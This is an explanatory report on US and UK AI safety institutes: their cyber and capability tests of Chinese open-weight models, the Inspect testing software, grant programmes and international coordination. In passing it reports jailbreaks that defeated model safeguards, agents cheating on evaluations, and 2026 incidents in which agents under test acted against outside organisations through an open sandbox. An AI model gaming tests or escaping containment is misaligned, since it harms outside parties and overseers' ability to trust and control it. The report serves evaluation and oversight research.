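CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It found that the model trailed the American frontier by about eight months and performed much like OpenAI's GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own results, the model was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

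The choice of benchmarks explains much of this disagreement. DeepSeek V4 Pro did well on the tests in DeepSeek's technical report and worse on several the company had left out. CAISI says it fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked those the model did badly on. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on a science test to check that it was running the model correctly.

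The table gives scores from CAISI's later report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. They are percentages, rounded to whole numbers.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive (285 hacking challenges) | 32 | 39 | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| ExploitBench (attacks on known browser flaws) | not tested | 21 | 38 | 41 | 57 |
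| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44 | 42 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 74 | 75 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics competition) | 96 | 96 | 97 | 96 | 98 |

The models all score close to 100% on the mathematics test, so it can no longer separate them. The contrast between the two programming tests is more informative. DeepSeek V4 Pro is 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 34 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. Models may have seen the public problems in training, which would inflate their scores. PortBench may also require skills in which DeepSeek's model is weaker.

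The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model it found that performed about as well as DeepSeek's and did not cost much more per token. The comparison covers only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out money spent on failures.

Prices per token explain why DeepSeek's model was cheaper on some tests and OpenAI's on others. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input, but about a fifth as much for input its system had recently processed and stored. An agent that rereads the same files many times would benefit from DeepSeek's pricing, but a user who submits a different long document each time might pay more.

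### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published a month later, concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Its overall capability matched that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding. But the model scored 42% on PortBench, well below the 60% that the older Opus 4.6 scored in CAISI's tests.

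The security results were more favourable. CAISI took 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, chose the one that worked best against each model in practice runs, and tried it on new examples. None of these attempts succeeded against GLM-5.2. The model also withstood more attempts by the automated attack system than other open-weight models did, though fewer than the American models. The automated test used only one kind of attack and one malicious task, so it is weak evidence about hijacking in general.

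GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used known tricks to get round its refusals. When they asked it to develop attacks step by step without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. CAISI treated these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since anyone who downloads it can remove its tendency to refuse.

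### Kimi K3 and the joint assessment

Kimi K3 came from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, which released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before that deadline. Speed mattered because nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. Working quickly meant a narrower assessment, partly because of how the model was hosted.

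One test, ExploitBench, measures how powerful an attack a model can build from a known flaw in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it in an average of 20.

On The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly available closed models had already done so, the best of them in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access.

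CAISI's overall cyber score for Kimi K3 rests on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the scores for other models. The 24% figure for GLM-5.2 also deserves some caution, because CAISI had reported 21.4% for the same model on the same benchmark less than a week earlier, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The rise is larger than that error would normally explain, which suggests that something in the set-up had changed.

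### How far open-weight models trail

UK AISI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that UK AISI found the gap had narrowed during the year. CAISI estimated a gap of 8 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is not directly comparable because the two estimates measure different things.

| Model | Subjects | Lag behind American models |
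|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | All five | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | All | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber only | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Cyber only | About 4 months |

On cyber tasks, CAISI's estimates fall at the lower end of the British range. Kimi K3's result on The Last Ones implies a similar lag of about five months, since its average of 17 steps in July was close to the 16 that UK AISI had reported for Opus 4.6, a model from February. The eight-month figure is higher mainly because it includes other subjects and describes an earlier model. The two institutes also compare different groups. CAISI compares countries, while UK AISI compares open with closed models, but the groups overlap because the best open-weight models in 2026 were mostly Chinese.

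Expressing a lag in months can understate the difference in ability. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 came out within about three months of each other, but GPT-5.5 scores 261 points higher on CAISI's scale, which means its odds of solving a given task are about 4.5 times as high. When the frontier moves that fast, a model four months behind may be much less dangerous than the leaders. If the lag stays the same, however, its developer will have a model as dangerous as today's leaders in about four months.

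The tests of GLM-5.3 show how much the apparent gap depends on the task. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight one so far. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports the lag as around four months. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks, whereas GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a separate, somewhat different set.

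Anthropic competes with Z.ai and restricts access to its own strongest models, so it has an interest in presenting open-weight models as dangerous. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. GLM-5.3 also refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests, which supports the general point.

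### Objections to the comparisons

CAISI has a conflict of interest because it assesses Chinese models while also working to get other countries to adopt American ones. Its reports nevertheless include results that favour the Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. The work on Kimi K3 also involved a second government, though one that is a close US ally. Independent tests of the same models would be a stronger check than CAISI's assurance that it chose its benchmarks in advance.

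Another objection is that CAISI's equal token limits, though fair in one sense, don't show what each model can do at its best. CAISI gave every model the same agent software and limited each to 1 million weighted tokens per task on CTF-Archive and PortBench. (The weighting counts output in full and input at a fraction, because input is cheaper.) UK AISI found that larger budgets can change the differences between models, so the measured gap might be wider or narrower at a higher limit. CAISI did make some allowances for individual models. For example, it used Z.ai's recommended prompt on the mathematics tests because GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without it.

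Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, a private benchmark that provides some of the clearest evidence that Chinese models are behind. Publishing it would let developers train on the answers, and the test would soon lose its value. CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench and its scoring method, which would let others judge the design without seeing the tasks.

The capability tests were also run with the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, switched off to measure what the models could do. The public gets a more restricted version of GPT-5.5, while anyone can run GLM-5.2 without such filters. The gap in the capabilities available to an ordinary criminal is therefore smaller than the gap in the scores, and for some tasks GLM-5.2 could even be more useful.

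### Guidance on testing and monitoring

CAISI also publishes guidance for other testers. NIST AI 800-2, in draft in early 2026, recommends practices for making automated evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST AI 800-3 argues, according to NIST, that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model when they analyse results.

The advice matters because, as in the earlier 30-task example, the margin of error depends on whether the testers treat the tasks as a sample from a larger set. If a report gives only the score and the error, readers can't tell which assumption the testers made. UK AISI's HiBayES also requires analysts to state their assumptions, and CAISI makes its own public in its formula for comparing models.

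NIST AI 800-4 covers monitoring AI models after release, which can catch problems that appear only when users try tasks nobody tested or developers update the model. It describes current practices and the main difficulties, based on workshops NIST held with practitioners and a review of the research literature. The document helps researchers find gaps in monitoring methods but is not specific enough for a company to use as a finished procedure.

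CAISI studied some problems before they became urgent. By March 2026 it had published a study of how agents cheat on evaluations, four months before UK AISI's analysis of cheating on cyber tests. It had also asked the public how to secure AI agents and received about 400 submissions, which it planned to use for guidelines. After the summer's incidents, in which agents under test acted against outside organisations, the renamed centre issued key practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation.

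### Outside partners and government buyers

CAISI has signed a research and development agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for studying data without exposing it. Such software could help with a common problem in AI testing, where an evaluator wants to keep its questions secret and a developer wants to keep its model secret. Ordinary tests require one of them to trust the other. CAISI uses similar agreements to obtain private benchmarks and data from METR, RAND, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and several universities.

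CAISI has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. Under the agreement, CAISI supports evaluations when the government procures AI for USAi, the GSA's service for giving federal agencies access to AI models. A company can ignore a voluntary guideline, but it has a reason to do well on a test that a large customer consults. This could give CAISI more influence than its legal status suggests, provided that officials consider the results when they buy.

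### A centre without its own law

The American centre is still not established by law. The commerce secretary re-established it in June 2025, and a later secretary could reorganise it again. H.R. 9363, the House bill that would give the centre $20 million a year, has a Senate counterpart, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3952. Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Senate bill on 26 February with two Democrats and another Republican, and the Senate referred it to the commerce committee.

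S. 3952 would require NIST to set up the centre within 90 days of the bill becoming law. The centre would help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. It could assess systems using only public information or what companies volunteer, so the bill would make the centre permanent without giving it the power to demand access.

The bill lists seventeen functions, including testing AI systems, protecting them against cyber-attacks, labelling AI-generated images and identifying occupations that need more training. It does not explicitly include comparing American and Chinese models, which takes up much of CAISI's published work. A centre with $10 million a year would struggle to do everything on the list well. The government has also since replaced the name used in the bill, Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s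 rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the new federal term more aspirational than accurate, which is awkward for an agency that depends on precise definitions.

The centre's place within the government is also unclear. NIST says the centre is still industry's "primary point of contact" for testing and research on commercial AI systems. But on 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names three other leaders, who come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, not from NIST or the Commerce Department.

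The new body reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, while CAISI's acting director also has to run the whole of NIST, a job Arvind Raman held in August, according to NIST. CAISI could supply the new body with technical evidence, as it already does for other agencies through TRAINS. But if companies come to think that the White House makes the decisions, they may have less reason to give a small measurement centre early access to their models.

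## Building a research field with tools, grants and shared methods

Neither institute has enough staff to study every risk that worries its government, so both try to get other people to do some of the research. Araujo and colleagues counted this field-building as part of the institutes' research function. Most examples are British. UK AISI gives away its testing software, pays outside researchers and works with other governments on common methods. In its 2025 agenda, AISI said it published its priorities partly to "galvanise other research bodies" and to encourage funding.

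### Inspect

In May 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, the software it uses to run many of its tests, under a licence that lets anyone use or change it. Ian Hogarth, then the institute's chair, hoped it could be "a building block" for safety institutes, research organisations and academia, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform*.

UK AISI's *Inspect*, the software's documentation, divides a test into three parts:

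- The **dataset** holds the questions, each with a correct answer or instructions for grading.
- The **solver** is the procedure for getting an answer out of the model. It may be a single prompt or an agent with tools.
- The **scorer** compares the answer with the correct one.

The documentation's first example uses the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether a person understands that someone else can hold a false belief. In one question, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to say where Hannah will look for it. The correct answer is the pantry, because she moved it herself. The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, collects its answer, and then prompts it to criticise and improve that answer. The scorer also uses a model, because the answer may be a long explanation.

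The test takes fewer than 20 lines of code. To try it on another company's model, a researcher only has to change the model's name in the command that starts the test. A difference in scores is then more likely to come from the models than from the set-up. A researcher can also easily keep the dataset and scorer but change the solver, to find out how much tools or better prompting would improve the result.

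Tests of agents add a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can run commands. In a capture-the-flag example from UK AISI, the agent has a command line, a to-do list and three attempts to find the flag.

UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025) explains how the isolation works. Inspect runs outside the sandbox. When the model asks to run a command, Inspect sends the command into the sandbox and returns the output, so the model has no direct access to the testing software. Testers decide which tools the model has, how hard it would be for the model to break out into the host computer, and what it can reach over a network. A simple programming test may need only a light container, while a high-risk test may need a virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer.

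A sandbox blocks only the access that its settings restrict, and in the July 2026 incident the testers had left internet access open. The toolkit came with a protocol for choosing settings that match the risk.

### A common collection of tests

Researchers who use Inspect still need tests to run in it. The code for a published benchmark often works only with the set-up it was written for, so each organisation has to adapt it. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire, who created Inspect, complained that this led to duplicated work and a lack of peer review. To address these problems, he announced Inspect Evals in November 2024. It is a public collection of benchmarks that anyone can run in Inspect with one command. UK AISI developed it with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Jay, the collection's head of technology, says that Arcadia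 Impact now runs it under contract to UK AISI.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how volunteers do much of the work on the repository. A manager leads five to ten engineers for five weeks. Each volunteer writes a plan for converting a benchmark, gets comments on it, then writes the code, which another volunteer checks. The programme is also meant to train people who may later work in the field. UK AISI paid for development and maintenance, while Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, supported the coordination of the volunteers.

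The main check on a converted benchmark is whether a leading model scores within 5% of the original result. Larger differences are fairly common, because authors often leave out details such as their exact settings. To limit costs, volunteers often run only 10% to 20% of the questions or cap their spending at $100.

A sample that small can make the check unreliable. On a 500-question benchmark, a 10% sample is 50 questions. If the model answers half of them correctly, the standard error is about 7 points, so even a perfect copy would fall outside a 5-point margin nearly half the time. A faulty copy could also fall within it by chance. Abbas and colleagues accept that sampling adds noise and may miss rare but important cases.

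They also warn that a mistake in a popular collection could spread to everyone who uses it, and that "evaluation monocultures" could leave important abilities untested. Shared code makes mistakes easier to find because more people read it. But two laboratories that share a faulty test will get the same wrong answer, so they won't see the conflicting scores that could have alerted them if they had used separate versions.

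The maintainers of the public collection compare models without trying to bring out each one's best performance, because there are too many possible prompts and tools to try. A low score in the collection is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. UK AISI does try to bring out a model's best performance in its own tests for dangerous capabilities.

### Instructions for building a laboratory

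In June 2026 the institute went further and published much of what it knows about running a testing laboratory. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* describes five layers:

| Layer | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | Write and score tests, using Inspect |
| Isolate | Contain agents according to the risk |
| Connect | Track and control the cost of calls to companies' models |
| Run | Give researchers computers, data and a place to work |
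| Scale | Run the largest open-weight models on supercomputers |

Organisations can adopt a single layer or use all five as a plan for what the institute calls "building their own AISI". This could save a small country's institute years of engineering, but it would still have to find a supercomputer and persuade companies to give it early access to their models.

### Who uses the tools

By June 2026, more than 240 people had contributed code to Inspect, and the collection had more than 200 tests. Both figures come from the institute, and the first doesn't include people who only run tests with Inspect. Individual cases are better evidence that the tools changed how others work.

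Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, replaced its own testing software with Inspect after a three-month trial. The company's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that converting tests for partners had been painful, and that it expected Inspect to gain features that would take Apollo months to build. Apollo had worried about losing control over design decisions, waiting longer for new features, and spending weeks moving its existing tests. Inspect's maintainers reassured it by adding many requested features by the next morning.

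METR has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect and calls the software "absolutely central" to its evaluations. UK AISI also helped CAISI adopt the sandboxes for its agent tests.

There is less evidence about AI companies and universities. Allaire wrote that frontier developers were among the first contributors, and Beaumont (2025), the institute's director, said in *Our 2025 year in review* that companies and academics around the world use the tools. *Extending Inspect Framework* (2025) describes an add-on from a student research programme in Cambridge. None of this shows how many university laboratories rely on Inspect, or whether companies use it for the tests that determine whether a model is released.

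### The first grants

UK AISI uses grants partly to study problems that its own staff are poorly placed to investigate, such as the effects of AI in courts or hospitals. Its first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety programme, opened to applications in October 2024. "Systemic" refers to the social systems and infrastructure in which people use AI, rather than the models themselves.

According to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, the programme received more than 300 applications from universities, businesses and non-profits. Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, led the assessment. More than 150 outside reviewers produced a shortlist of 82, which an expert panel assessed before UK AISI made the final choice. In April 2025 it announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total.

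Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham received a grant to develop ways of investigating AI incidents and learning from them. The Health and Safety Executive's research centre is studying AI in hazardous industries with a partner organisation, and a team at Ulster University is examining the use of AI agents in judicial decisions. These projects start from the places where people use AI, which is close to what the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for when it objected to testing models in isolation.

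UK AISI expected important findings within 12 months. As of late October 2026, its *Blog* listed no post about the projects' results, so their value is hard to judge. The researchers may have published their results separately.

In November 2024, the institute tried another approach, offering a bounty for new tests of dangerous capabilities and for agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. Unlike a grant, which pays for research with an unknown result, a bounty usually pays for a particular product. Bounties can suit test-writing because a chemist or a hacker outside government may think of a task that the institute's staff would miss.

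The UK government followed in March 2025 with the Challenge Fund, a £5 million programme for work on AI security, such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. UK AISI's *Grants* gives a range of £50,000 to £200,000 per project, so the fund could support 25 to 100 projects. Academic institutions and non-profits in any country could apply. Shortlisted applicants typically spent two weeks working on their proposals with a research sponsor from the institute's staff. Applications closed on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement website.

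The Challenge Fund asked for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". That is the right condition for a programme meant to enlarge a field, because paying for work that would happen anyway adds nothing to it. The condition is hard to enforce, though, because every applicant has a reason to claim the project depends on the grant.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI's largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, pays for research on alignment and control. The institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the charitable funder Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic among its backers. By February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and others had joined, and total funding had reached £27 million.

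UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* defines the scope by two questions: how to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. A longer list of research areas falls under these questions. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says UK AISI deliberately chose areas that "the AI safety community currently underrates". The institute invited people from other disciplines who had never considered the subject.

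Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers could also get computing time, which many university departments cannot afford, and regular advice from the institute's alignment staff. Private investors offered venture capital for ideas that might become products.

Applicants first sent in a short proposal, which the institute assessed for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to improve their plans with a research sponsor. A panel independent of the sponsors then judged the full applications. This separation matters because a sponsor who has spent a month improving a proposal will probably want it to succeed.

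UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If the whole £27 million went to those projects, they received an average of about £450,000 each. The original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects at that average, so the later backers may have nearly doubled the number of projects.

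The institute described three of the projects when it announced the awards:

- **LawZero**, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing an AI system with two parts. One proposes hypotheses and the other checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The system also keeps track of where its information came from and how far to trust it.
- **Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues**, economists at Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember and what it should forget, a choice that designers of human institutions do not have.
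- **Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli** at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. With present methods, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on. If the new method works at scale, researchers might be able to steer training towards safer ones.

Funding from AI companies raises a question about independence. OpenAI's share is £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, or about a fifth of the total. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, so a company could favour research that suits its products over research that might embarrass it. There is no sign that any company has done so, but outsiders could not tell without the scores, which the institute has not published.

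Personal connections raise a similar question. According to Transformer, Bengio is on the project's advisory board, along with Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board. Bengio's non-profit then received a grant. Few people have the expertise to advise on alignment, and some of them will naturally also lead strong projects. The application guidance contains no rule on advisers with links to an applicant, though the institute may have dealt with such cases privately.

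Long-term funding is uncertain. In February 2026 the institute said applications for the next round would open that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A gap in funding could undo some of the first round's work. For example, an economist who moved into alignment research for a grant may have to return to economics when it ends, especially if the grant paid for a temporary post.

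### A common summary of the evidence

Governments also need some agreement about the evidence before they can cooperate, and the International AI Safety Report is meant to provide it. Bengio chaired the interim version, which appeared in May 2024, and UK AISI coordinated it. It reviewed AI progress and risks and set out where scientists disagreed.

The report reviews existing research and includes no new experiments. It can still help to build a field by showing new researchers and grant-makers which questions remain open. It also gives ministers in different countries the same starting point, including on matters that experts have not settled.

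AI research moves too fast for an occasional long report to stay current, so shorter "key updates" now come out in between. The first covers new capabilities and their risks. The second, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), covers how researchers, companies and governments manage those risks, including better techniques for training safer models and monitoring their outputs. Its secretariat used an address at DSIT, then UK AISI's parent department.

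### The network of institutes

The institutes' network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models.

By December 2025 it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Beaumont said the change reflected a shared commitment to rigorous evidence. By contrast, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI takes part to promote practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The new name suits both governments because they can agree on how to measure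 a model without agreeing on why.

In July 2025 the institutes reported on a joint test of AI agents that aimed to improve testing methods. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber-security threats. If several laboratories run the same agent on the same tasks and get different results, the difference must come from chance or from the set-up, such as the tools, the time limit or the grader, rather than from the model. Such differences are more likely with agents than with simple questions, because an early change can alter every later step.

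The network has since tried to write down what its members agree on. CAISI hosted them in San Diego in December 2025, together with people from industry and other technical organisations. In February 2026 the network published a list of key practices and open questions for automated evaluations. The members met again in Seoul, and UK AISI reported in July that they had continued the work there.

NIST calls the February consensus "preliminary" and says it reflects many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft guidance on automated tests. The other members may have found the American draft persuasive, or they may have had nothing comparable to offer, since few of them have published much testing of their own. The agreement covers method but not how dangerous a model must be before someone should hold back its release, which is harder for ten governments to agree on.

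### Whether the field has grown

Several counts have risen since the institutes opened:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors to Inspect | Over 50 (November 2024) | Over 240 (June 2026) |
| Tests in Inspect Evals | Over 70 (July 2025) | Over 200 (June 2026) |
| Applications to a UK AISI grant programme | Over 300 (Systemic Safety) | Over 800 (Alignment Project) |
| Projects funded by that programme | 20 | 60 |
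| UK AISI's technical staff | Over 30 (May 2024) | Over 100 (2026) |

These figures measure the institute's activity more than the size of the field. Some of the 800 applications probably came from people who already worked on alignment, and others from people who described existing work in new terms to fit the call. A count of all papers or researchers would not isolate the institute's effect on the field either, because AI companies and charities were expanding their spending in the same years. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 recipients. One recipient, Apollo Research, also uses Inspect, so even a single organisation's growth can have several causes.

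The applications suggest that a lack of funding limits the field more than a lack of interest. About 7% of applications succeeded in each of the two programmes, and 41 of the 101 proposals on the Alignment Project's shortlist received no grant, although some of those may not have deserved one.

A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar at the start, so a later difference in their publications or careers would be good evidence of the grants' effect. UK AISI has the scores needed for such a study.

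### Narrower research and fewer academics

A large funder can also narrow a field, because researchers tend to propose what they expect it to pay for. The Alignment Project makes this less likely by choosing underrated areas and funding economists and physicists. But the institute still decides which areas are underrated, and a researcher who thinks its whole approach is mistaken is less likely to get a grant.

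The grants have also moved towards security, following the institute's own shift. The Systemic Safety awards include work on disinformation, trade union members and privacy around wearable devices. The Challenge Fund concentrated on security threats, and the Alignment Project concentrated on "safety and security risks from misaligned systems". Research on the everyday social effects of AI is therefore a smaller part of the later programmes, though other public funders may support it.

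The institutes could also weaken universities by hiring their staff. UK AISI advertises that it has recruited senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. When a professor leaves, a department loses a supervisor as well as a researcher, so fewer students may enter the field.

The institute has also sent money to universities, which took part in 17 of the 20 Systemic Safety projects. The Alignment Project's computing time lets academics run experiments that they could otherwise do only at a company. Some of the people the institute hires might otherwise have left for industry, where they would have been less free to publish. Nobody has counted how many people have moved in each direction, and a £200,000 grant can pay for a few years of a junior researcher's time but cannot replace a professor.

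## How this research differs from university and company research

In its founding paper for the British institute, DSIT promised research that "cannot or is not taken forward" by universities or companies. This includes tests they cannot run without secret knowledge of how hostile states attack computer networks, as well as studies they could carry out but have little reason to. DSIT also wanted the institute to complement the private firms that evaluate AI systems, not compete with them.

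The table compares the usual conditions in each setting, though all of them have exceptions.

| | University | AI company | Safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | Researchers, within what funders will pay for | Managers and researchers, with products and reputation in mind | The institute, guided by government and security priorities |
| Unreleased models | Rarely available | Its own | Several companies' models, if they agree |
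| Secret government knowledge | Almost none | Little | Available through security agencies |
| Records of how people use AI | Small public samples | Full records for its own products | Whatever companies share |
| Computing power | Usually modest | Very large | Public supercomputers |
| Time to a result | Months or years | Often days or weeks | Days or weeks for model tests, longer for other studies |
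| Outside checks | Peer review | Few, apart from invited testers | Peer review for some papers, seldom for model tests |
| Publication | Expected | When it suits the company | Partial, with high-risk details kept secret |
| Who acts on the result | Anyone who finds it useful | The company | Companies and ministers, if they choose |

A company knows its own model better than outsiders do and can test it at every stage of training, but it can't run the same tests on a competitor's unreleased model. University researchers can test any publicly available model, but usually with the developer's safeguards on, so they often can't tell whether an attack failed because the model lacked the skill or because a filter blocked it. UK AISI can give several companies' unreleased models the same task with the filters off, and design the task with people who know how real attackers work.

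The institute knows much less than the companies about how people use AI. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that only the companies have full records of users' conversations and safety incidents. When companies work with academics, they typically restrict access to data and require approval before publication.

The institutes often have to publish faster than journals allow. In July 2026 they published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 a week after its release. UK AISI's first large persuasion study, by contrast, appeared in *Science* five months after the preprint. Models' cyber skills improve so quickly that a journal article about the newest model would probably be out of date by the time it appeared.

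Publishing without peer review makes mistakes more likely to go unnoticed. Outside researchers found the error in the institute's debate theorem because they could read the proof, but they could not have found one in a cyber test whose tasks are secret.

### What companies and universities study

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to a single category.

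| Area | What researchers try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, including when answers are hard to judge | 31 |
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness | Make models behave well on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Find and reduce tendencies to seek power | 3 |
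| Honesty | Make models report their beliefs accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms | Build deliberately flawed models to study | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Control | Limit the harm a misaligned model could do | 0 |

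The four largest areas account for 69 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues attribute this concentration partly to three incentives: a company's reputation, the rules it has to follow, and the usefulness of its products. For example, companies have an incentive to do research on human feedback because it makes chatbots more helpful as well as safer.

Companies have less reason than government laboratories to build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a dangerous trait, such as deception, so that researchers can study it. Publicity about such a model could alarm customers and encourage regulation. A company that has demonstrated a danger may also find it harder to deny negligence if its product later causes harm. A government laboratory has no AI product to sell, so these risks are smaller for it.

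The count leaves out unpublished research and most papers whose first author worked elsewhere. Google DeepMind, for example, had studied interactions between AI systems, but none of that work met the criteria. A zero in the table therefore doesn't mean that a company did no research on the topic.

Strauss and colleagues covered a longer period, from January 2020 to March 2025, and included universities. They found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. For most comparisons, they divided the credit for joint papers according to how many authors came from each institution.

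By that measure, the universities produced more than twice as many papers on generative AI as the companies (3,578 against 1,527). But the companies' papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for this work than any of the six universities.

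The companies concentrated on alignment and testing models before release. Universities did most of the influential research on bias. Both paid little attention to what happens once people use the models. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. A search for terms such as persuasion, sycophancy and addictive design found 6 company papers and 16 university papers, none about addiction or relationships with chatbots.

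These figures are approximate. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for particular words, so they would have missed studies of emotional dependence that used different terms. They also used an OpenAI model to help sort the papers, and it could make the same kinds of errors as any automatic grader. Citation counts partly reflect how famous a company's models are.

Companies may also have become more secretive. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that companies published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023. The drop was steepest at Google DeepMind, which may have held research back for competitive reasons.

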